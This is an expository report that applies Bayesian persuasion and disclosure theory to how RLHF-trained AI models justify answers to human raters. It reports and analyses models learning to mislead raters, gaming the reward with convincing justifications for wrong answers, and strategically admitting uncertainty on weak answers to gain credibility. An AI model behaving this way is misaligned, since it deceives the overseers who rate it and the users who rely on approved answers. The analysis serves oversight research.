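# Bayesian persuasion and strategic disclosure as models of how AI systems justify answers to human raters

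## Raters, answers and justifications: the setting and its terms

Bayesian persuasion and strategic disclosure are strands of economic theory about a party who chooses what someone else sees before that person makes a decision. For example, a prosecutor picks the forensic tests that a judge will read about, or a seller picks which inspection reports to publish. Companies that build AI chatbots have set up something similar. They train their models on the judgments of raters who read an answer and whatever the model offers in support of it, and who often cannot fully check either. Economists can use their models to calculate exactly how often well-chosen evidence can lead a careful reader to accept something false. Whether those results apply to chatbots depends on how raters and training runs work.

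### How feedback training works

Feedback training means training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a reward model that imitates them, score highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard three-stage recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers start with a language model that has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on good answers until it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Next they show people several of the model's answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

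The reward model's output is a single number for the prompt and the whole response together. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, give the usual assumption that links this number to what people choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

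If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either one. If one answer leads by a point, about 73% of people would pick it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% would. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would fit the recorded choices equally well.

The final stage then raises the expected score of the model's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible answers for each prompt. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift far and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

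Lambert stresses that RLHF is now one part of a larger process. For mathematics and much of coding, developers can have a program check the result and reward the model for passing, without human judgment. They use human preferences where no such check exists. Companies also run the three stages more than once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and reward models, so later raters read answers from a model that earlier raters' choices have already shaped.

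### Correct, approved and high-scoring

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do for every training example. Approval is one person's conclusion, typically reached under a time limit. The reward-model score is an automatic prediction of that conclusion, and it is the only one of the three that the training algorithm raises directly.

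Their programming task shows how far apart these can be. Each problem came with an average of 34 unit tests (small checks that run a program on one input and compare the output), and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, people who judged programs by hand wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters and above the 0.49 correlation between actual correctness and the raters' verdicts. The reward therefore imitated a human judge reasonably well, but it also gave a 1 to programs that passed two easy tests and failed on large inputs.

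On their other task, answering questions about a long text, the model had to give an answer and an argument for it. This report uses "justification" to mean anything offered in support of an answer, including arguments, quotations, citations, tests, proofs and stated reasoning. One of the reward models for this task learned from human verdicts on the answer and argument together, and it gave the pair a single score. Training could therefore raise the score by improving the answer or by improving the argument for the same answer, and the score did not distinguish the two. Because each question had only two options, the argument could vary much more than the answer.

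This would hardly matter if checking took no effort, because raters would approve all the correct answers and no others, and the only way to win more approval would be to get more answers right. But the passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and raters had three minutes. An ordinary reader can read perhaps a fifth of such a text in that time. For the rest, raters have to rely on the argument and the impression it makes. Wen and colleagues list the shortcuts that earlier studies found: people overlook subtle errors, and they approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

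Lambert points out that the answer a rater prefers in preference data is often incorrect, since it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. Even when both answers are wrong, the rater picks one, and the reward model learns from that choice. He also describes how, when training heavily optimizes an imperfect score, the score keeps rising while the quality that users care about peaks and then falls. The outputs can become wordy and confident without being more helpful.

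Studies of misled raters often report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Suppose raters judge 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and approve 36 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, while the share of approved answers that are wrong is 18 out of 54, or a third. Wen and colleagues found in a trial that feedback training raised the false positive rate. They computed it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that both versions faced the same questions.

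### What a justification does to a rater's belief

The economic vocabulary comes from models of communication, among them the one that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, introduced. The sender is the party who chooses what to show. The receiver sees it and decides. Here the trained model is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The rater's prior is the probability, before seeing the justification, that the answer is right. The posterior is that probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

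posterior = (prior × share of right answers that come with this justification) / (share of all answers that come with this justification)

For the 100 answers above, the prior probability that an answer is right is 40%. Suppose the model attaches a supporting quotation to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones have a quotation, so a rater who sees one should believe the answer is right with probability 36/54, or about 67%. Of the 46 answers without a quotation, only 4 are right, so the posterior for those drops to about 9%.

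The rater's belief changes because the model attaches quotations to 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. The formula has no separate term for how well the quotation is written. If the model attached quotations to right and wrong answers equally often, seeing one would leave the belief at 40%. If further training raises the share of wrong answers with a quotation from 30% to 80%, the correct posterior after seeing a quotation is only 36/84, about 43%. A calibrated rater, meaning one whose posteriors are correct given how the model chooses its justifications, would lower her belief accordingly, while a rater who still uses the old frequencies would stay at 67%. If she approves every answer with a quotation, her approvals rise from 54 to 84 in a hundred and her false positive rate from 30% to 80%, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

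### The approval threshold

A belief of 67% does not yet settle whether to approve. That depends on what each mistake costs. Write p for the posterior, W for the cost of approving a wrong answer and R for the cost of rejecting a right one. Approving costs (1 − p) × W on average, and rejecting costs p × R. Approval is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

p ≥ W / (W + R)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. It is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad. If approving a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, it is three quarters, and the quotation that persuaded the calibrated rater at 67% is no longer enough. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) scales the costs to add up to one, which makes the threshold equal to the cost of approving wrongly. It also assumes a prior below the threshold. Otherwise the receiver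 would approve without evidence, and the sender would have nothing to gain by showing any.

In a study, a rater's threshold for approving an answer depends partly on how raters are paid. Wen and colleagues paid question-answering raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, regardless of the type of error, which implies a threshold of one half. They counted an answer as approved when the rater's stated confidence in it was above 50%. Raters who judged programs were paid by confidence, from $9 for being certain and right down to $1 for being certain and wrong, with $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater who thought the odds were even could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, compared with $2 for saying they were unsure. The researchers wanted to discourage raters from choosing "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidences as true probabilities.

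A user who runs the program may lose far more from a hidden bug than from discarding good code, and would want a higher threshold than the rater's pay implies. The threshold models also don't directly match most preference data, in which raters pick the better of two answers instead of approving or rejecting one. The threshold is then the rater's posterior probability that the rival answer is correct. A wrong answer that looks 45% likely to be right beats one that looks 40% likely, though neither would clear a threshold of one half. The threshold models can account for this if raters choose by likely correctness, but they are less useful if raters choose by tone.

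### Three families of model

The economic models of a sender and a receiver that matter here differ in whether the sender can lie and whether, before the facts are known, the sender is bound to a rule for what to show. Fréchette and colleagues built a single game in which they could vary both, and recovered three classic theories from it.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a procedure for producing evidence, and the receiver sees which procedure it is before it yields a result (Kamenica, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, 2019). The sender can choose a lenient test but cannot distort its result. Models of hard evidence, which go back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, drop the commitment. In a recent version, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), the sender learns the truth and then decides what to reveal, and every message must be verifiable. Cheap talk, which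 goes back to Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper, requires neither commitment nor verifiable messages. The sender can send any message whatever the truth, and messages have no direct effect on payoffs. *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes that the receiver also does not know the sender's rule in advance.

| Family | Bound to a rule in advance? | Can the sender lie? | Example in an AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
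| Persuasion | Yes, and the receiver knows the rule | No, results arrive undistorted | A test suite fixed before the program exists, with every result shown |
| Hard evidence | No | No, but the sender may hide things | Passing tests that the rater can rerun, with the failures left out |
| Cheap talk | No | Yes, any message is possible | A sentence claiming that the model has checked the answer |

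The two questions interact. In the game that Fréchette and colleagues analyse, stronger commitment makes communication more informative when the sender can misreport and less informative when the sender can only conceal. The theory predicts that communication is equally informative in both cases under full commitment. How much a rater should learn from a justification therefore depends partly on its family, and a single AI answer may contain material from more than one family.

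The models require a payoff and a process that raises it, but not intentions, despite words like "sender" and "lie". In Fréchette and colleagues' game, the sender earns 1 if the receiver takes the favourable action and 0 otherwise, regardless of the truth. A reward model that imitates raters gives a policy much the same payoff, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earns it. Kamenica's survey similarly treats a school's grading scheme as a signal defined by the statistical relation between students' abilities and their grades.

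*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies this reading to RLHF, describing the trained model's text as a signal that optimisation has shaped to persuade. Its claim that RLHF delivers the *optimal* signal is stronger than the training procedure supports. The reward model only approximates the rater, the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and no training run reaches a true maximum. The economic models describe the evidence that a fully optimised policy would show, so they are better for identifying limits than for predicting what a particular chatbot will write. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour in their trial unintended, because nobody had prompted the model to mislead or designed a reward for it.

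## Bayesian persuasion: how often a rational rater can be led to approve wrong answers

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender can change the decision of a receiver who reasons correctly and knows exactly what the sender wants, and how to calculate the size of the effect. Their calculation gives an upper limit on how often a calibrated rater will approve wrong answers, however well a model has learned to justify them.

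### The prosecutor and the judge

Their example has a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor earns 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report whatever it finds.

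If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than half. If he orders a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40. When the judge reads "guilty", she knows that half of the defendants with that result are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

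The judge reasons correctly. A perfect investigation would make her certain about the 30 guilty defendants, but she only needs even odds to convict. The prosecutor therefore adds innocent defendants to the "guilty" group until her belief that a defendant in it is guilty falls to one half.

### The average posterior equals the prior

Whatever the prosecutor does, Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, to average to her prior. In the example, her belief in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The same rule applies to the quotations in the previous section, where 54 answers at 67% and 46 at about 9% average to the rater's prior of 40%. Evidence that raises a belief when present must therefore lower it when absent.

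Economists call a set of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the condition is also sufficient: for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The sender can therefore choose among spreads of beliefs, which is much easier than searching through every possible investigation, and then work backwards to the investigation with this formula:

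chance of a result when a given state is true = (posterior for that state after the result × how often the result occurs) / prior for that state

For innocent defendants and the result "guilty", this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7, which is the 30 out of 70 above.

### Finding the best evidence with the concave closure

We can find the best spread of beliefs by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 for beliefs of one half or more, so the graph is a single step.

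An investigation that leads to one of two beliefs can be drawn as a straight line between two points on the curve. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior, because the weights that average the beliefs also average the payoffs. For example, a line from a belief of 0.2 (payoff 0) to a belief of 0.6 (payoff 1) has a height of 0.25 at the prior of 0.3. The prosecutor would win a quarter of his cases with that investigation, fewer than with a perfect one.

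Moving either end of the line to the left raises its height at the prior, 0.3. The left end cannot go below 0, and the right end cannot go below 0.5 because the judge would stop convicting. The line between those two points has a height of 0.6 at the prior, the highest possible.

Repeating this for every prior gives the concave closure, the lowest concave curve on or above the payoff curve. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. In the example, the concave closure climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to one half, and stays at 1 after that. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from any investigation, and its distance above the payoff curve is the sender's gain from persuasion. If the payoff curve is already concave, the sender gains nothing and may as well reveal nothing. If the payoff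 curve is convex, bending upwards throughout, the sender does best by revealing everything.

This construction is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked with Richard Stearns for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. They worried that American negotiators might reveal the nature of the US arsenal through their conduct over a series of conferences. In their model, two players repeat the same zero-sum game indefinitely, and only one knows which of two possible games it is. Working out how much that player should reveal through his moves is mathematically the same problem as the prosecutor's. Aumann and Maschler solved it with the same curve, and Kamenica and Gentzkow name their work as one of the two closest precedents for their own.

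### What the best evidence looks like

In the prosecutor's ideal investigation, every defendant the judge acquits is innocent. If some guilty defendants got the result "innocent", the prosecutor could redesign the investigation so that they got "guilty" instead. That would add convictions and make the "guilty" result more believable.

Whenever the judge convicts, she is also indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she clearly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could include a few more innocent defendants among those she convicts without changing her decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties. When the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. When the evidence leaves her in doubt, she is indifferent between two actions, apart from some special cases that they rule out by assumption.

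This means that all the rater's mistakes are among her approvals. A quality check on her rejections would find no mistakes, making the process look flawless. Her approvals are also fragile because she is right on the boundary between approving and rejecting, so a little extra information about an approved answer would be worth having. Whether it is worth looking for depends on how much effort checking takes, which a later section covers.

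### The ceiling on wrong approvals

A rater who approves or rejects answers has the judge's role, and the trained model has the prosecutor's. Here p is the prior probability that an answer is right and t is the approval threshold, with p below t. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of receiver, and the bound on approvals below appears in one of its proofs. The two bounds after it are this report's own arithmetic, as are the worked numbers in the rest of this section unless a source is cited.

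The rater approves an answer only if her posterior is at least t, and her posterior for the answers she rejects cannot be less than 0. Her average posterior is therefore at least t times the share she approves. Since the average has to equal p,

share of answers approved ≤ p / t

An approved answer is wrong with probability at most 1 − t, because the rater is calibrated and her posterior is at least t. Multiplying this by the largest possible share of approvals gives

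share of all answers that are wrong and approved ≤ p(1 − t) / t

Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total. Dividing by that gives the third limit:

false positive rate ≤ p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

The sender can reach all three limits at once by attaching a convincing justification to every right answer and to just enough wrong answers to bring the rater's posterior down to t.

As a running example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a rater approves an answer only if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to be right. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The model's justifications can lead her to approve at most 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, of the answers. At that maximum, she approves all 600 right answers and 150 wrong ones. The wrong approvals are 15% of all answers, and the false positive rate is 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. Without justifications she would approve nothing,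 and with justifications that always revealed whether an answer was right, she would approve only the 600 right ones.

The ceiling also applies to senders who do not commit to a rule in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's gain in their model is at least as large as in any other communication game with the same payoffs, including cheap talk and the selective disclosure of hard evidence. The ceiling does depend on the rater being calibrated, and the next section deals with raters who do not know the policy. Yu, Tang and colleagues also point out in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* that people often fail to update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

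It is unclear whether training brings a model near the ceiling. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train small language models to persuade another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained models became significantly more persuasive, including to receivers from two other model families not used in training. The researchers attribute the improvement to the senders giving more information and better calibrated claims, which they say Bayesian persuasion predicts. This suggests that ordinary training can move a model toward the behavior the theory describes. But the receivers were language models, not people, and becoming more persuasive does not show that any sender found the optimal rule.

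### More accurate models can have a higher ceiling

A more accurate model can get more wrong answers past the rater, as long as its accuracy is below the rater's approval threshold. The limits below are for a threshold of 80%.

| Accuracy of the model (p) | Most answers approved | Most answers wrong and approved | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 16.7% |
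| 60% | 75% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 93.75% | 18.75% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

At an approval threshold of 80%, a model can get up to one wrong answer approved for every four right ones. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 75% therefore produces 150 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 but increases the number that can win approval from 150 to 187 or 188. Once accuracy reaches the threshold, every wrong answer can be approved, so the ceiling is the model's error rate, 1 − p, which falls as accuracy improves.

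In every row up to the threshold, exactly 20% of approved answers are wrong. Someone who uses only approved answers gets more of them from the better model, at the same quality. So a high false positive rate does not by itself show that the rater has become easier to fool. A calibrated rater has good reason to trust a more accurate model more, which makes it hard to compare measured false positive rates between models of different accuracy.

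Once p reaches t, the rater approves every answer without further evidence, so evidence that sometimes lowered her belief below t would only reduce approvals. The theory therefore predicts that the models raters already trust will give the least informative justifications.

The highest false positive rate also depends heavily on the threshold. For the model that is right 60% of the time, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% cuts the rate from 37.5% to 16.7%, while lowering the threshold to 70% raises the rate to 64.3%. A rater with a low threshold has preferences closer to the sender's, so the sender needs to tell her less. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the more general point that bringing the preferences of sender and receiver closer together can reduce the information that passes between them.

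### What the rater gets out of it

Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70. The investigation gives her real information but no benefit, because whenever it changes her mind, she is indifferent between the new verdict and the old one.

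The same holds for the rater in the running example, if only her own costs count. A threshold of 80% means approving a wrong answer costs her four times as much as rejecting a right one. If she rejects all 1,000 answers, she wrongly rejects 600, at a cost of 600. With optimal justifications she wrongly approves 150, which also costs her 4 × 150 = 600.

Her share of correct verdicts, however, rises from 40% when she rejects everything to 85% when she follows the justifications (600 correct approvals and 250 correct rejections). A developer who tracks agreement with the truth would conclude that the justifications had more than doubled the rater's accuracy. But she has replaced 600 mistaken rejections with 150 mistaken approvals, each of which is a more serious error.

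On average, a calibrated rater does no worse with a justification than without one, since she can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, this suggests the receivers are not fully rational. So if raters in an experiment did worse on average with justifications than without them, that would point to miscalibration rather than strategic evidence alone.

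This protection covers the rater but not the user. If a rater has a threshold of one half, like the question-answering raters in Wen and colleagues' study, and the model is right 40% of the time, she can end up approving 80 answers out of 100, half of them wrong, and lose nothing by her own standard. For a user who minds a wrong answer four times as much as a missed right one, the 40 wrong approvals add up to a loss of 160, compared with 40 if the rater had rejected everything. Developers can therefore harm users through the way they pay raters, even if every rater reasons perfectly.

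### Answers that are partly right

Real answers are rarely just right or wrong. A program may fail only on one unusual input, and a summary may get a minor date wrong. Babichenko and colleagues describe a method for cases with several quality levels and a receiver who accepts or rejects. The sender ranks the levels by how much the receiver gains from accepting them, then groups them together, starting with the best, until the receiver's average gain from accepting the whole group drops to zero. The receiver accepts everything in the group and rejects the rest.

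Suppose the rater gains 1 point from approving a right answer, loses 1 from approving an answer with a minor error and loses 4 from approving a seriously wrong one. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 20 have minor errors and 20 are seriously wrong. Approving all the right answers gains the rater 60 points, and approving all the answers with minor errors loses 20. The remaining 40 points are enough to offset the loss from 10 seriously wrong answers, so the sender can get 90 answers approved. If the rater lost 4 points for every error, minor or serious, the sender could get 75 approved.

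The sender gets all the minor errors approved and gives up the worst ones first, and being open about those is part of the strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car is not for them, which makes him more credible to everyone else. A model trained on approval could similarly learn to admit uncertainty about its weakest answers while presenting moderately flawed ones with full confidence. A user might reasonably take these admissions as a sign of honesty, but the theory shows why they are not enough to establish it. Like the rater with her bag of 90 answers, the buyers in the salesman example gain nothing on average.

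### Choosing between two answers

When raters compare two answers instead of approving or rejecting one, the effect of strategic evidence depends on whether one sender controls the evidence for both answers.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) restates the general result that, if the receiver has n options, a single sender needs at most n different signals, each recommending one option. When a rater chooses between two answers, the sender's best evidence therefore amounts to a recommendation that the rater has no reason to disobey.

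Suppose that answer A is right 40% of the time and answer B 60%, independently of each other, and that the sender earns 1 whenever the rater picks A. Out of 100 pairs, A alone is right in 16, B alone is right in 36, and both are right or both are wrong in 48. The sender can recommend A in the 16 pairs where it is better, in all 48 ties and in 16 of the pairs where B is better. Given that recommendation, A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, so the rater loses nothing by following it. She then picks A, the less accurate answer, in 80% of comparisons. She ends up with a right answer 60% of the time, the same as if she had always picked B without seeing any evidence.

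The rater does much better when each answer has its own sender, as when two companies' chatbots compete for the same vote. Boleslavsky and Cotton studied an organisation that relies on applicants for evidence about their own proposals. When it can fund only one of two proposals, the applicants produce more informative evidence than when it can fund both, and the organisation is better off unless the prior strongly favours accepting both. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, find that identical senders each disclose more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit. *Competition in Information Disclosure* finds that a sender who faces a stronger opponent discloses more aggressively.

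Suppose two senders compete to have the rater pick their answer, and each sender's answer is right 60% of the time. In one equilibrium, each sender proves its answer right a third of the time and otherwise leaves the rater with a posterior spread evenly between 0 and 80%. Against a rival who does this, a sender's chance of winning rises in a straight line as the posterior for its answer goes from 0 to 80%, and the point for a proven answer lies on the same line. That line is the concave closure of the chance of winning, so the sender can't gain by disclosing differently. There is no longer a fixed bar, so a sender gains nothing special by aiming just above one. The rater picks a right answer about 79% of the time, compared with 60% without evidence and 84% with complete evidence.

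Pairwise comparison may not protect raters in feedback training, because the two answers often come from the same model. A habit that makes wrong answers look right then helps both answers, and no rival model is rewarded for exposing it. Pairs from independently trained models fit the theory of competitive persuasion better, but the theory still requires the rater to know how each model selects its evidence.

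### Raters with different thresholds

Training data usually come from many raters, some stricter than others. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works if the sender knows how approval thresholds are distributed but not which rater will see an answer. The sender's payoff at each belief becomes the share of raters who would approve at that belief, and the sender takes the concave closure of this new curve.

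Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and 80% of raters have an approval threshold of 80% while the other 20% have a threshold of 95%. If the sender aims its justifications at the lenient majority, those raters approve 75% of answers and the strict raters approve none, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If it aims at the strict raters, every rater approves the same 63% of answers. The sender therefore does better with the second plan, which lowers the maximum false positive rate from 37.5% for the lenient majority to 7.9% for all raters. This holds as long as strict raters make up more than about 16% of the total. Below that share, the sender does better by aiming at the lenient raters.

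This protection depends on the sender being unable to tell raters apart. If the sender can show each rater different evidence, it can persuade each one separately, and the figure for lenient raters returns to 37.5%. A single reward model trained on everyone's pooled judgments resembles the case where the sender cannot tell raters apart. Raters would lose the protection if a system adapted its justifications to each user.

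Babichenko and colleagues study a sender who doesn't know the receiver's threshold, only that she prefers better quality. They measure the sender's worst-case regret, which is the gap between the approval rate it could have had by knowing the threshold and the rate it gets. The best plan keeps this gap to at most 1/e, about 37 percentage points, however many quality levels there are. By their formula, the gap is about 31 points if 60% of answers are of the top quality. The plan uses justifications of continuously varying strength instead of one convincing kind and one unconvincing kind, which is probably closer to the justifications that chatbots write.

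Raters may also misjudge how accurate the model is. Kamenica reports that Alonso and Camara extended the theory to senders and receivers with different priors, and that the concave closure still applies because a fixed function converts the receiver's posterior into the sender's. In the running example, if the rater believes that the model is right 75% of the time when the true figure is 60%, she will reach her 80% threshold even when three quarters of the wrong answers come with a convincing justification. Her false positive rate can then be 75%, twice the ceiling for a calibrated rater, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

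## Commitment and knowledge of the policy: two premises of the ceiling

In the running example, a model can get at most 37.5% of its wrong answers past a calibrated rater. This ceiling assumes that the model commits to a policy in advance and that the rater knows the policy. Trained models are only partly committed to a policy, and raters rarely know what it is. Weak commitment makes a calibrated rater harder to persuade, so the ceiling still holds. It is more serious when the rater doesn't know the policy, because the rater can then accept far more than 37.5% of the wrong answers.

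### Does anything bind a trained model to a rule?

Suppose the law no longer obliged the prosecutor to report what his investigation found, and he could say whatever he liked about each defendant. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that the judge would then ignore him and acquit everyone. Convictions would fall from 60 in 100 cases to none.

The difference comes from the 40 innocent defendants whom the ideal investigation clears. If he were free to choose, the prosecutor would call them guilty too, and the judge knows it. His ideal investigation treats identical innocent defendants differently, and he keeps to it only because he has to. Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions and for all but a negligible set of preferences, commitment helps the sender if and only if the sender's best rule needs to randomize, sending different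 messages in the same state. A model's best rule also randomizes, since it makes only some of the wrong answers look convincing.

A trained model has something like commitment. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed while raters judge a batch of answers, so every rater faces the same policy, and that policy cannot change after an answer turns out to be wrong. In principle, someone could measure how often the policy attaches a convincing justification to right answers and to wrong ones, and publish both figures. Raters would then have everything they need to apply Bayes' rule.

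In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a rule knowing that the receiver will react to it. The judge's reaction limits the prosecutor. The case against commitment is that feedback training usually lacks this limit, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. If the policy begins attaching convincing justifications to another 100 wrong answers, the reward model scores them as highly as before. Training therefore fits the policy to the raters' existing habits. This is close to the condition that Kamenica and Lin impose on a cheap-talk sender, whose messages must be best given how the receiver already responds.

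The commitment lasts for one round of rating and ends at the next update. Raters can react only in the next round, when they judge a new policy, and the developers then use those judgments to train another one. No one certifies to the raters how often the current policy makes a wrong answer look convincing, and the developers would know only if they measured it.

### What a sender loses when commitment is partial

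Even if a rater cannot see the rule, she may be able to see how often each kind of message appears. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can break the announced rule only in ways that leave these frequencies unchanged. For example, a university cannot start giving every student an A without anyone noticing.

Their main example is a used-car dealer with 100 cars, 30 of them good. A buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the dealer would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones, as the prosecutor does with defendants. But she earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one, so she would gain by failing all the good cars and passing 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 fails. Since they expect this swap, no car sells. A school that earns 2 for placing a strong student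 and 1 for placing a weak one would lose by making the same swap, so employers can trust its grades.

A model that earns the same reward for every approval falls between the dealer and the school. Moving a convincing justification from a right answer to a wrong one changes neither the number of approvals nor the reward. Lin and Liu prove that if the sender's payoff does not depend on the truth, every rule is credible in their sense. So raters who could monitor the share of answers with a convincing justification (75% in the running example) would not need to see the rule itself.

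This result is fragile because the sender is indifferent between keeping the rule and breaking it, so a small extra reward for either would decide the matter. The model, like the school, has a reason to keep the rule if its reward includes a check for correctness, as it often does in mathematics and coding. Like the dealer, it has a reason to break the rule if raters slightly prefer confident errors to correct answers full of caveats.

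*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) weakens commitment in another way. The sender announces a procedure for producing a report, but the report follows it only with some fixed probability. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses what the report says. The receiver sees the report without knowing which happened.

Their condition gives an exact cut-off of 62.5% for the running example, where 600 of 1,000 answers are right. When the rule does not bind, the model attaches a convincing justification to every answer. If the rule binds 70% of the time, the other 300 answers include 120 wrong ones that look convincing. The ceiling allows 150, so the rule can let through another 30 wrong answers, and the rater still approves 750 answers. If the rule binds 62.5% of the time, the unbound answers use up the whole allowance, so the rule has to be perfectly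 honest about the rest.

If the rule binds only 60% of the time, at least 160 wrong answers look convincing. A convincing answer is then right with probability at most 600/760, or about 79%, which is below the rater's 80% threshold. She therefore rejects everything, and approvals fall from 750 to zero. In general, the rule has to bind with probability at least one minus the highest false positive rate at which she still accepts convincing answers. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that, whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of commitment.

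Weaker commitment can help the receiver if she has more than two options. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a firm chooses between no investment, a small one and a large one, and a government that wants as much investment as possible commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With full commitment, the firm earns an average profit of 1/4, the same as without a report. When the bank follows its procedure only two thirds of the time, the government has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. Below two thirds, the report is useless. Lipnowski and colleagues note that this benefit cannot arise when the receiver can only approve or reject, because the sender's best evidence then either stays the same or disappears. Raters who grade answers on a scale are closer to the firm, since they have more than two options.

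Evidence that the sender cannot fake can partly replace a binding rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses what to disclose after seeing results and can still bring the receiver to the same beliefs as a committed sender would. The receiver allows for the selection, and the experiment behind the disclosed result can differ substantially from the usual best one. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the prosecutor can also reach his full payoff in some equilibrium, but some other senders cannot. The ceiling is therefore most relevant to justifications that raters can verify, and a model that offers only assertions should persuade a calibrated rater much less.

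### A rater who doesn't know that the policy has changed

This example drops the assumption that the rater knows the policy. An old version of the model makes 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones look convincing. Out of 1,000 answers, 540 right ones and 80 wrong ones look convincing, so a convincing answer is right about 87% of the time. A rater with a threshold of 80% is correct to approve it. Further training then raises the share of wrong answers that look convincing to 80%, with no change in accuracy.

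| For 1,000 answers, 600 of them right | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that look convincing | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers that look convincing | 80 | 320 |
| Chance that a convincing answer is right | 87% | 63% |
| Answers approved by a calibrated rater | 620 | 0 |
| Answers approved by a rater who assumes the old policy | 620 | 860 |
| Her false positive rate | 20% | 80% |

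The unaware rater approves 80% of wrong answers, more than twice the ceiling, because her figures are out of date. A calibrated rater would have stopped approving once more than 135 wrong answers, about 34%, looked convincing.

The rater is also worse off than if she had seen no justifications, which cannot happen on average to a calibrated rater. With a wrong approval still counting as four wrong rejections, her 80 wrong approvals and 60 wrong rejections under the old policy give a loss of 380, compared with 600 for rejecting everything and 1,340 under the new policy.

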